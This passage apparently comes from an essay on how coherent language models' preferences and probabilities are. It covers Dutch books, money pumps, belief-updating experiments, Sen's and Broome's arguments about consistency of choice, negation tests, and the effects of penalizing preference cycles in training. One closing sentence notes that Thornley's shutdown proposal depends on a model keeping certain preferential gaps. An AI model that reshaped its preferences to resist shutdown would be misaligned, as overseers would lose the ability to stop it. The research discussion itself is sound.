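Another way to avoid cycles is to have the judge score each answer separately, since fixed scores always form a ranking. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared this method with pairwise judging in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* by rewriting the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrites changed the winner in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but only 9% of comparisons based on separate scores. Separate scores also produced many more ties. Ties were correct in their test of equally good answers, but a coarse scale could also hide real differences.

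### From contradictory probabilities to a sure loss

The simplest test of a model's beliefs is to ask the same question several times. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) did this with questions chosen so that ambiguity or indifference could not explain a contradiction. Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves, but models that researchers had trained on a narrow task to study a particular flaw often did.

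Answers to different questions can also conflict. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that it will not. If it treats its probabilities as fair prices, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.10 and gets back $1, so it loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. If the two probabilities added up to less than 100%, the model would lose money by selling both tickets instead of buying them.

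The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if it is coherent, meaning that some probability distribution fits all of them. The size of the loss depends on the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore counts only whether a Dutch book exists, because doubling every bet doubles the loss. Andrews and Sarkar instead limit the total stake to $1 and calculate

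largest guaranteed profit = max over bets b of [ min over outcomes j of Σ b(i) · (M(i,j) − p(i)) ]

Here p(i) is the model's probability for event i, b(i) is the stake on it, and M(i,j) is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. A negative stake is a bet against the event. In the rain example, the bettor sells the model two tickets that pay 50 cents each, collects 55 cents, pays out 50 and keeps 5.

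The profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. In the example, the closest coherent pair is 55% and 45%, which changes each probability by five points, and the profit is five cents. The two numbers match in general if distance means the largest change to any one probability. The average profit of 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2 therefore means that making its 14 stock forecasts coherent would require moving at least one of them by 19.9 percentage points or more, on average. For GPT-OSS 120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, the figure was 0.2 points.

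Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. The way Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions mattered more. The model's incoherence rose when they mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70% or told the model to start by counting past returns. It nearly disappeared when they put all 14 events in one prompt. In the gamble experiments by Song and colleagues, by contrast, models became less coherent when they could see their earlier choices. One possible reason is that a model can adjust 14 probabilities to fit one another while writing a single reply, but cannot revise choices it has already made.

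The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while their average squared errors ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A forecaster can also be perfectly coherent but inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by 150% tomorrow.

### Changing beliefs and acting on them

A model can also be incoherent over time. If it gives an event a 50% chance now but expects its forecast to average 60% after new evidence, a bettor can profit by trading with it before and after the evidence arrives. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that the largest sure loss, as a share of the model's initial wealth, is D/(1 + D), where D is the distance between the current forecast and the expected later one. In this example D is 0.1, so the largest sure loss is about 9.1%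 of the model's initial wealth.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested how seven models updated their beliefs about whether a patient had diabetes. The researchers gave each model some of the patient's measurements and asked for the probability of diabetes, then gave it the rest and asked again. They also asked the model how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been. For example, if the first probability is 20% and the new evidence is three times as likely with diabetes as without it, the second should be 43%.

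The average squared gap between the two probabilities ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers describe these as mismatches of about 24 and 50 percentage points, although their abstract gives a maximum average difference of 30 points. Both figures can be correct because squaring gives large gaps more weight. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, despite the extra information.

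These probabilities came from the model's next-token probabilities for "T" and "F", which may be a poor measure of what it believes. More encouragingly, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that pre-trained models' consistency with Bayes' rule correlated strongly with model size (r = 0.906).

In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues asked models for the probability of real events and then had them bet on those events at market odds. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the market price implies 60%. Every model bet in line with its own probabilities at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side more than half the time.

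The prompt for the bets included the market odds, which the model had not seen when it gave its probability. A sensible forecaster might move towards the market after seeing the odds, which could explain smaller bets or no bet, but not bets on the wrong side. For example, a forecaster who moves from 70% to 65% when the market is at 60% still has reason to bet on the same side.

The way researchers measure beliefs may also explain part of the mismatch. In a third experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether they defended confident answers more often than uncertain ones. They scored this consistency from −1 (perfectly inconsistent) to 1 (perfectly consistent). On one set of factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 when confidence came from token probabilities and 0.64 when it came from repeated answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026)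 finds that the probabilities models state in words are relatively good measures of the beliefs behind their actions, especially for highly capable models.

### Scoring without an answer key

Preference tests and probability tests have similar rules. The table lists the three belief tests that *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses.

| Comparing two options | Giving probabilities |
|---|---|
| Swapping the options leaves the winner unchanged | Describing the same event differently leaves its probability unchanged |
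| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | Rain on Monday is no more probable than rain this week |
| The opposite question gets the opposite answer | The chances of rain and no rain add up to 100% |

None of these tests requires knowing the correct answers. For example, a researcher can find a cycle in preferences among summaries without knowing which summary is best. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) used logically related questions to evaluate forecasts immediately, without waiting for the events. Andrews and Sarkar asked about stock returns on a single day ten years ahead and found a guaranteed profit of about 0.8 cents per dollar staked.

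Both kinds of inconsistency can also be expressed as a loss. For beliefs, the loss is the profit from the best Dutch book. For preferences, Andrews points to money-pump indices, which measure how much someone could extract from contradictory purchases. In the earlier coffee and tea example, the model paid $10 for each basket, although each cost only $8 in the other week. If those prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket for $8 and sell it to the model for $10, making $4 on every $20 the model spent. These indices are positive exactly when the purchases violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference, but they can jump after a tiny change in what the model buys, which makes them awkward to use in training.

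A model could pass both kinds of test and still fail to combine its beliefs and preferences when it acts. Andrews suggests a third test, based on a theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. The model spends a budget on claims that each pay out in one possible state of the world. The researcher then checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function can explain all its purchases, even if those probabilities differ from the ones the model states. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no one who had run this test on a language model. The models that Pal and colleagues tested might do better on it, because they mostly bet in the same direction under two different objectives, even when those bets contradicted their stated beliefs.

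## Where the analogy between logic and preference fails

The idea that consistent preference is a kind of logic goes back at least to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey measured how strongly people believe something by the bets they would accept, and argued that the laws of probability extend formal logic from certainty to partial belief. A contradiction is then the extreme case of a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who is certain that a shop is open and also certain that it is closed would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is open and another $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is closed. Only one ticket can pay out, so they would lose $1.

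Ramsey worked out people's beliefs from their choices between gambles, so his theory needs axioms about preference too. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, notes that Ramsey regarded these axioms as laws of thought, like those of deductive logic, and attributes a similar view to the philosopher John Broome. Ramsey's *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript, presents probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On this view, the rules for belief and the rules for preference belong to one theory. Breaking either kind of rule also looks like the same mistake, valuing one thing in two ways. The person with the two tickets prices the shop's being open at both $1 and nothing, and someone whose preferences form a cycle seems to value A highly compared with B but poorly compared with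 C.

The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and held that transitivity is part of what it is to have preferences. He compared preference with length. If someone measured three rods and reported that the first was longer than the second, the second longer than the third and the third longer than the first, we would suspect that a rod had shrunk or the ruler had slipped, because measuring length makes no sense unless "longer than" is transitive. In Davidson's view, we attribute preferences similarly, by fitting what a person says and does into a largely rational pattern. If a diner seems to have cyclic preferences among three dishes, they may have changed their mind between choices, or we may have misunderstood one of the choices.

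Taken strictly, Davidson's argument would mean that nobody can have cyclic preferences, and a cycle would only show that the chooser has no preferences among those options. It is more plausible as a claim about the whole pattern of choices. If 2% of a chooser's triples are cycles, we can still work out what it prefers, but if 25% are, there are no preferences to work out. The argument is a good reason to expect mostly transitive choices from anything that has preferences, but not to expect every triple to be transitive.

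The form of preference statements does not rule out a cycle. "A came before B, B before C and C before A" is impossible because of what "before" means, but "A beat B at chess, B beat C and C beat A" has the same form and is often true. The analogy therefore depends on whether "is preferred to" behaves more like "before" or like "beat", and there are several reasons to doubt that it behaves like "before".

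### Choices are not true or false

Suppose a traveller believes that the train arrives before the coach, the coach before the ferry, and the ferry before the train. At least one of these beliefs must be false. But a commuter can choose the train over the coach one day, the coach over the ferry the next, and the ferry over the train the day after.

The commuter faces a practical counterpart to the contradiction when all three services run on the same day. Whichever one they take, they prefer one of the others, so they cannot follow the rule of never taking an option when they prefer another available one. This is a real difficulty, but it is a conflict between the preferences and a rule for choosing, and the commuter could drop that rule and still get to work.

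A better reply is that preferences express beliefs about what is better. If "better than" is transitive, as "longer than" is, then someone who judges A better than B, B better than C and C better than A has at least one false belief. In *Rethinking the Good*, Larry Temkin argues that how good an outcome is can depend on what it is compared with, which gives us reason to doubt that "better than" is transitive.

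Even if "better than" is transitive, the reply covers only preferences that express beliefs about what is better. Someone can pick tea over coffee without thinking that the world is better with tea in it. Whether a cycle in a language model's answers resembles a contradiction therefore depends on what the prompt asks. Wasson and colleagues asked which of two acts was morally worse, so a cycle in the answers may be a set of judgements that cannot all be true. Mazeika and colleagues asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and a cycle in those answers need not contain a false statement.

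### The slice of cake

The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that choices, unlike statements, cannot be consistent or inconsistent on their own. He calls the idea that they can "essentially confused", because nobody can judge the consistency of choices without referring to something outside them, such as an aim, a value or a norm. Gekker (2002), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and the Foundations of Rational Choice*, reports the underlying contrast that the statements "A" and "not A" contradict each other, but choosing x from a menu of x and y need not conflict with choosing y from a menu of x, y and z.

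Sen's best-known example is a guest who likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. Offered slices of 100 and 120 grams, the guest takes the 100-gram slice. When the host adds a 140-gram slice, the guest takes the 120-gram slice instead. These choices violate contraction consistency, which requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. The guest has done nothing unreasonable, even though this condition is one of the weakest in the theory of choice.

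The guest in the cake example always takes the smaller of two slices, and those choices fit a ranking, so they contain no preference cycle. But manners can produce a cycle. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) gives a version in which a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and keeps the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples you politely take the small one, which completes the cycle.

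Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish two ways a menu can affect a choice. In the cake example, the menu changes the standard for choosing, because whether taking a slice is rude depends on the other slices. In other cases, the menu only supplies information. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders fish over steak, then switches to steak on learning that the kitchen also serves frogs' legs, because the diner thinks only good restaurants serve them. The diner wanted a well-cooked steak all along and could have stated that wish without mentioning the menu.

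Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, examines three such cases and finds that contraction consistency survives better than Sen suggests.

| Choice from the smaller menu | Choice from the larger menu | How Baccelli restores consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The 100-gram slice over the 120-gram slice | The 120-gram slice, once there is one of 140 grams | The guest takes the second-largest slice both times |
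| Tea with an acquaintance over staying at home | Staying at home, once the acquaintance also offers cocaine | Someone who knows about the cocaine would stay at home in both cases |
| No newspaper over the official one | The official one, when a dissident paper is also on sale | The reader's real preference is for a free choice of newspapers |

The guest could still violate contraction consistency with the slices described by rank, for example by taking the second-largest of three slices but the larger of two. Baccelli also argues that the guest does think about the slices by rank, so the new description isn't just a device to save the condition.

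Baccelli therefore doubts Sen's claim that every formal condition has reasonable exceptions, but accepts and even strengthens the claim that we can apply a condition only once we know something about what the chooser wants. Suppose the polite guest had a twin who made the same choices but cared only about getting more cake. The twin's choices would be incoherent and the guest's would not, even though both took the same slices. We need to know what the guest cares about even to say what the options were. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They show how to describe options so that the violations disappear, and add that this does not refute Sen's main point.

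This middle position is convincing. It keeps the consistency conditions, but a researcher cannot apply them to a bare list of choices. In practice, researchers may have to do so anyway. Sen (1995), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, accepts that there are still pragmatic reasons for this, even though any defence of the conditions has to refer to something outside the choices.

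### Describing a cycle away

If redescribing the options can make the polite guest's preferences coherent, it may be able to do the same for anyone's. Broome raised this worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities are boring, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains are frightening. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains to stay at home. He considers choosing Rome over the mountains cultured rather than cowardly.

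The cycle disappears if staying at home counts as two options. Maurice likes staying at home when the alternative is Rome but dislikes it when the alternative is mountaineering. His ranking, from best to worst, is then home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

But splitting an option into several according to its alternative removes any cycle, not just Maurice's, so without a limit on such descriptions, transitivity rules out nothing. Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat because of odd feelings about each pairing. These preferences are irrational given his aim, but they become transitive if Fiat counts as one option against Renault and another against Volkswagen.

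Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, a limit close to Gustafsson's. Maurice may therefore count staying at home as two outcomes, since one involves cowardice and the other doesn't. Herb may not do the same with Fiat, because the name of the other share on offer doesn't affect his return.

Logic needs a similar limit. "The bank is open" and "the bank is not open" do not contradict each other if one speaker means a riverside branch and the other a branch in town. We can find out whether two sentences are about the same bank by asking what the speakers meant, but applying Broome's limit requires a theory of what is worth caring about. Broome uses this argument to attack the view, usually traced to David Hume, that preferences can be irrational only if they conflict with one another or rest on false beliefs.

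The limit is also hard to apply to less obvious cases. Filipović imagines that Maurice, if left at home, would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down a real one. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different option, we have to know whether it makes staying at home worse. That depends on whether Maurice may reasonably treat the two evenings differently, so the argument is circular. And if feeling silly counts, it is hard to explain why Herb's feelings about pairs of shares do not.

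Mamou describes a test, proposed by James Dreier, that uses the chooser's own concerns. We ask Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying at home as it would be if Rome were the alternative. Nobody could face that choice, but if Maurice would rather stay at home, the cowardice explains the cycle and his preferences are rational. Someone who had not noticed the cycle would fail the test.

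Mamou objects with the example of another traveller, Mauricette, who has the same cycle for a different reason. Mauricette always prefers the mountains to staying at home, but feels homesick in Rome if home was the alternative. Dreier's test misses this because it checks home, and the option that changes is Rome. To catch every such case, one would have to test every option in every pairing. Each of the three options has two versions, one for each alternative, and these six versions form 15 pairs. Only three of those pairs are choices that anyone can actually face, and the other 12 can only be imagined.

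Filipović concludes that no limit of this kind works, and suggests giving up fine descriptions and accepting that transitivity is required in some areas of choice but not in others. Transitivity could then be required of an investor who wants only the highest return, but not of Maurice. Both this proposal and Broome's limit require someone to decide which considerations matter in which choices, but this proposal makes that decision explicit.

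Redescribing Maurice's options also does not protect his money. Suppose a trader offers Maurice, who is at home, a mountaineering trip for a small fee. Maurice pays because refusing would be cowardly, then pays again to swap the mountains for Rome, and a third time to swap Rome for home. The finer description lets us say that he bought an evening at home without cowardice, which the trader's first offer had put at risk, rather than that he fell for a money pump, as the coarser description implies. Either way, the trader has collected three fees and can repeat the offers tomorrow. Someone who employs an agent to handle money may therefore want to remove a preference cycle even if the agent could explain every step.

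### When "not better" does not mean "worse"

In classical logic, exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so "A is better than B" and "A is not better than B" are contradictories. "A is better than B" and "A is worse than B" are only contraries, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, cannot both be true but can both be false. Both are false when A and B are equally good or when there is a preferential gap between them.

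Liu and colleagues' test of negation invariance requires a model that picks A as better to pick B as worse. This treats "better" and "worse" as contradictories, although they are contraries and both can be false of A. The requirement is fair if the model ranks A above B. If it has no ranking, the forced-choice prompt still makes it pick one, and picking A as both better and worse need not mean that its views are contradictory.

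The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a model ranks 70% of pairs and always answers both questions about them correctly. The other 30% are gaps, where it picks at random each time. It will give opposite answers on half of these by luck, so its score is 85%. A model with no gaps that misreads the negated question in 15% of cases gets the same score, even though fixing its errors requires more careful reading rather than a way to decline.

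The coherence theorems do not show that a rational chooser would have no gaps because, as Thornley objects, they either assume completeness or do not concern it. A defender of the test therefore cannot use them to dismiss the argument above for depending on gaps. Gaps are also common outside preference. Broome (2021), in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, points out that sometimes neither of two colours seems redder than the other, yet they do not seem equally red. An orange-red and a purple-red could be such a pair. Broome argues that such cases arise because comparative words, including "better", are vague.

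If that is right, a negation test could fail for factual comparisons such as "redder" as well as for preferences. People can also be undecided about plain facts. Someone who does not believe that it will rain need not believe that it will stay dry, but it will still either rain or not. If a model cannot tell which of two cities is larger, making it guess is a reasonable test of its knowledge, because there is a correct answer. But when its preferences have a gap between two outcomes, the guess may not reflect any preference.

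A better test would let the model answer "neither" and count a failure only if it firmly calls the same option both better and worse. Some models might then answer "neither" to nearly everything, as happened in Mahajan and colleagues' dilemmas, so researchers would have to report how often each model gave that answer.

### How far an inconsistency spreads

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every other statement. The proof takes four lines.

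1. The museum is open.
2. The museum is not open.
3. The museum is open or the moon is made of cheese. (This follows from line 1, because "or" requires only one side to be true.)
4. The moon is made of cheese. (This follows from lines 2 and 3.)

A preference cycle has no such consequence. Someone with cyclic preferences over three desserts may still have coherent preferences over houses, because the dessert preferences imply nothing about the house preferences.

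How many preferences a cycle affects depends on where it falls among the chooser's other preferences. Suppose a chooser ranks ten options from 1 to 10 but makes one choice against the ranking, and a program infers further preferences by applying transitivity wherever it can.

| Choice against the ranking | Cycles among the 120 triples | Pairs for which the program infers both directions |
|---|---|---|
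| Sixth over fourth | 1 | 3 of 45 |
| Tenth over first | 8 | All 45 |

In the first row, the contradictions are confined to the fourth, fifth and sixth options, and the program can still conclude that all three are worse than the third. In the second row, the program infers that every option is better than every other, which is the closest preferences come to a logical contradiction implying every statement. Both rows have the same number of odd choices, so a researcher has to look at where the cycles are to tell whether the rest of a ranking is usable.

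In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, but most people hold some contradictory beliefs without going on to believe everything. Logicians have also built paraconsistent logics, in which this entailment does not hold. The contrast between logic and preference therefore applies to classical logic as a standard of inference, and we can infer little from it about how minds or models work.

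Gekker argues that Sen's examples need a non-classical logic. Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose a guest's standards are "if someone offers tea, accept" and "if someone offers tea and cocaine, stay at home". If the host offers both, classical logic implies that the guest should both accept and stay at home. In everyday reasoning, we conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, but withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Gekker formalises this kind of reasoning by reading the first standard as "normally, if someone offers tea, accept", so that the offer of cocaine overrides it.

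This makes the choices of Sen's guest logically acceptable, but by itself it would do the same for Herb's. Rules as specific as "normally, if the choice is between Fiat and Renault, take Fiat" never conflict, because each applies to only one pair. A list of such rules can therefore produce any cycle. Nonmonotonic logic has the same weakness as free redescription, and it too needs a standard from outside for judging which exceptions are reasonable.

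For an agent that trades, a single firm cycle can be as serious as a contradiction is in logic, because it can also affect choices outside the cycle. A trader who finds the cycle can repeat the money pump until the agent can't afford unrelated things, such as a house. One incoherent pair of probabilities is just as dangerous to someone who accepts bets of any size at those odds.

### Which choice to reverse

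If a model says that city A is larger than city B, B is larger than C, and C is larger than A, the remedy is to look up the populations. One or two of the answers must be wrong, because any order of three different populations agrees with at least one of them and contradicts at least one. The cycle alone does not show which answers are wrong. If the true order from largest to smallest is C, B, A, only the last answer is right, and reversing any single answer would produce a consistent but false ranking.

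When a model's values are inconsistent, there may be no fact to check that would show which one to change. Suppose a charity asks a model to compare three projects. The model picks the school over the clinic because it reaches more people, the clinic over the shelter because its effects last longer, and the shelter over the school because the need is more urgent. Reversing any one of these choices would remove the cycle.

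| Choice reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| School over clinic | Clinic, shelter, school |
| Clinic over shelter | Shelter, school, clinic |
| Shelter over school | School, clinic, shelter |

Each repair puts a different project first, so choosing how to make the model consistent means choosing which project gets the money. Transitivity is no basis for that choice, because all three rankings are transitive.

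A contradiction shows that at least one belief must be given up, but logic doesn't determine which one, just as it doesn't for preferences. Evidence about cities can show which belief is false, but in the charity's case each choice already has a good reason behind it, and further facts about the projects might leave all three reasons in place. Moral realists, who think moral questions have true answers independent of what anyone prefers, would say the projects also have a correct ranking. They may be right, but there is no agreed way to check what that ranking is.

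One way to remove a cycle of preferences is to reverse the weakest one. If the model picks the school over the clinic 95% of the time, the clinic over the shelter 90% and the shelter over the school 55%, reversing the last preference changes the least and gives the ranking school, clinic, shelter. This is sensible if the 55% reflects noise or a near-tie. But a choice probability measures how reliably the model gives an answer, not how good its reason is. The model might pick the shelter because its need is urgent, and urgency could be what the charity's donors care about most.

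Another possibility is to leave the three projects unranked, or to treat them as equal. The REPAIR method in effect does this when it gives every member of a simple three-way cycle a score of zero. The charity would then have to decide some other way, such as by splitting the money, drawing lots, or asking the people it serves.

### Reading scores and training for consistency

A consistency score means different things for different questions, even when the test and the percentage are the same.

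| Question for the model | What a cycle shows | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Which city has more people? | At least one answer is false | Look up the populations |
| Which investment has the higher expected return? | At least one choice fails the stated aim | Calculate the returns |
| Which act is morally worse? | At least one judgement is false, if "morally worse" is transitive | Compare the reasons for the three judgements |
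| Which outcome do you prefer? | No single ranking fits the answers, as described | Decide whose ranking the model should follow, or leave the options unranked |

Averaging such questions into one score would hide these differences. A five-point loss on cities is all error, but the same loss on preferences between outcomes could also come from gaps in the preferences or from considerations that apply to only some pairs.

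Researchers also have to decide what counts as the same option before they run a test. Suppose a user tells a travel assistant to book the best hotel that isn't the most expensive. With hotels at $100 and $150 a night, the assistant books the $100 one. When a third hotel at $200 appears, it books the $150 one. A test that compares the two bookings by name would record an inconsistency, although the assistant followed the instruction both times. If the user had asked for the best hotel under $180, the same switch would be a mistake, unless the new hotel revealed something about the others.

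Penalizing cycles has greater consequences in training, where the penalty changes the model as well as measuring its consistency. On factual questions, developers can combine the penalty with an answer key, which guards against answers that are consistent but false. On questions of value, a penalty for cycles alone is zero for each of the charity's three rankings, so the model will settle on one for reasons unrelated to the charity, such as which choice was easiest to change. Developers would at least need to record the cycle before training removes it and show the competing reasons to whoever is responsible for the decision.

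A penalty that also requires opposite answers to opposite questions would push the model to form preferences where it now has preferential gaps. That could be harmless when the options are two kinds of tea, but Thornley's shutdown proposal depends on the model keeping certain gaps. Developers who wanted to use both the penalty and the proposal would have to exempt the pairs of options in those gaps, or accept "neither" as a consistent answer.
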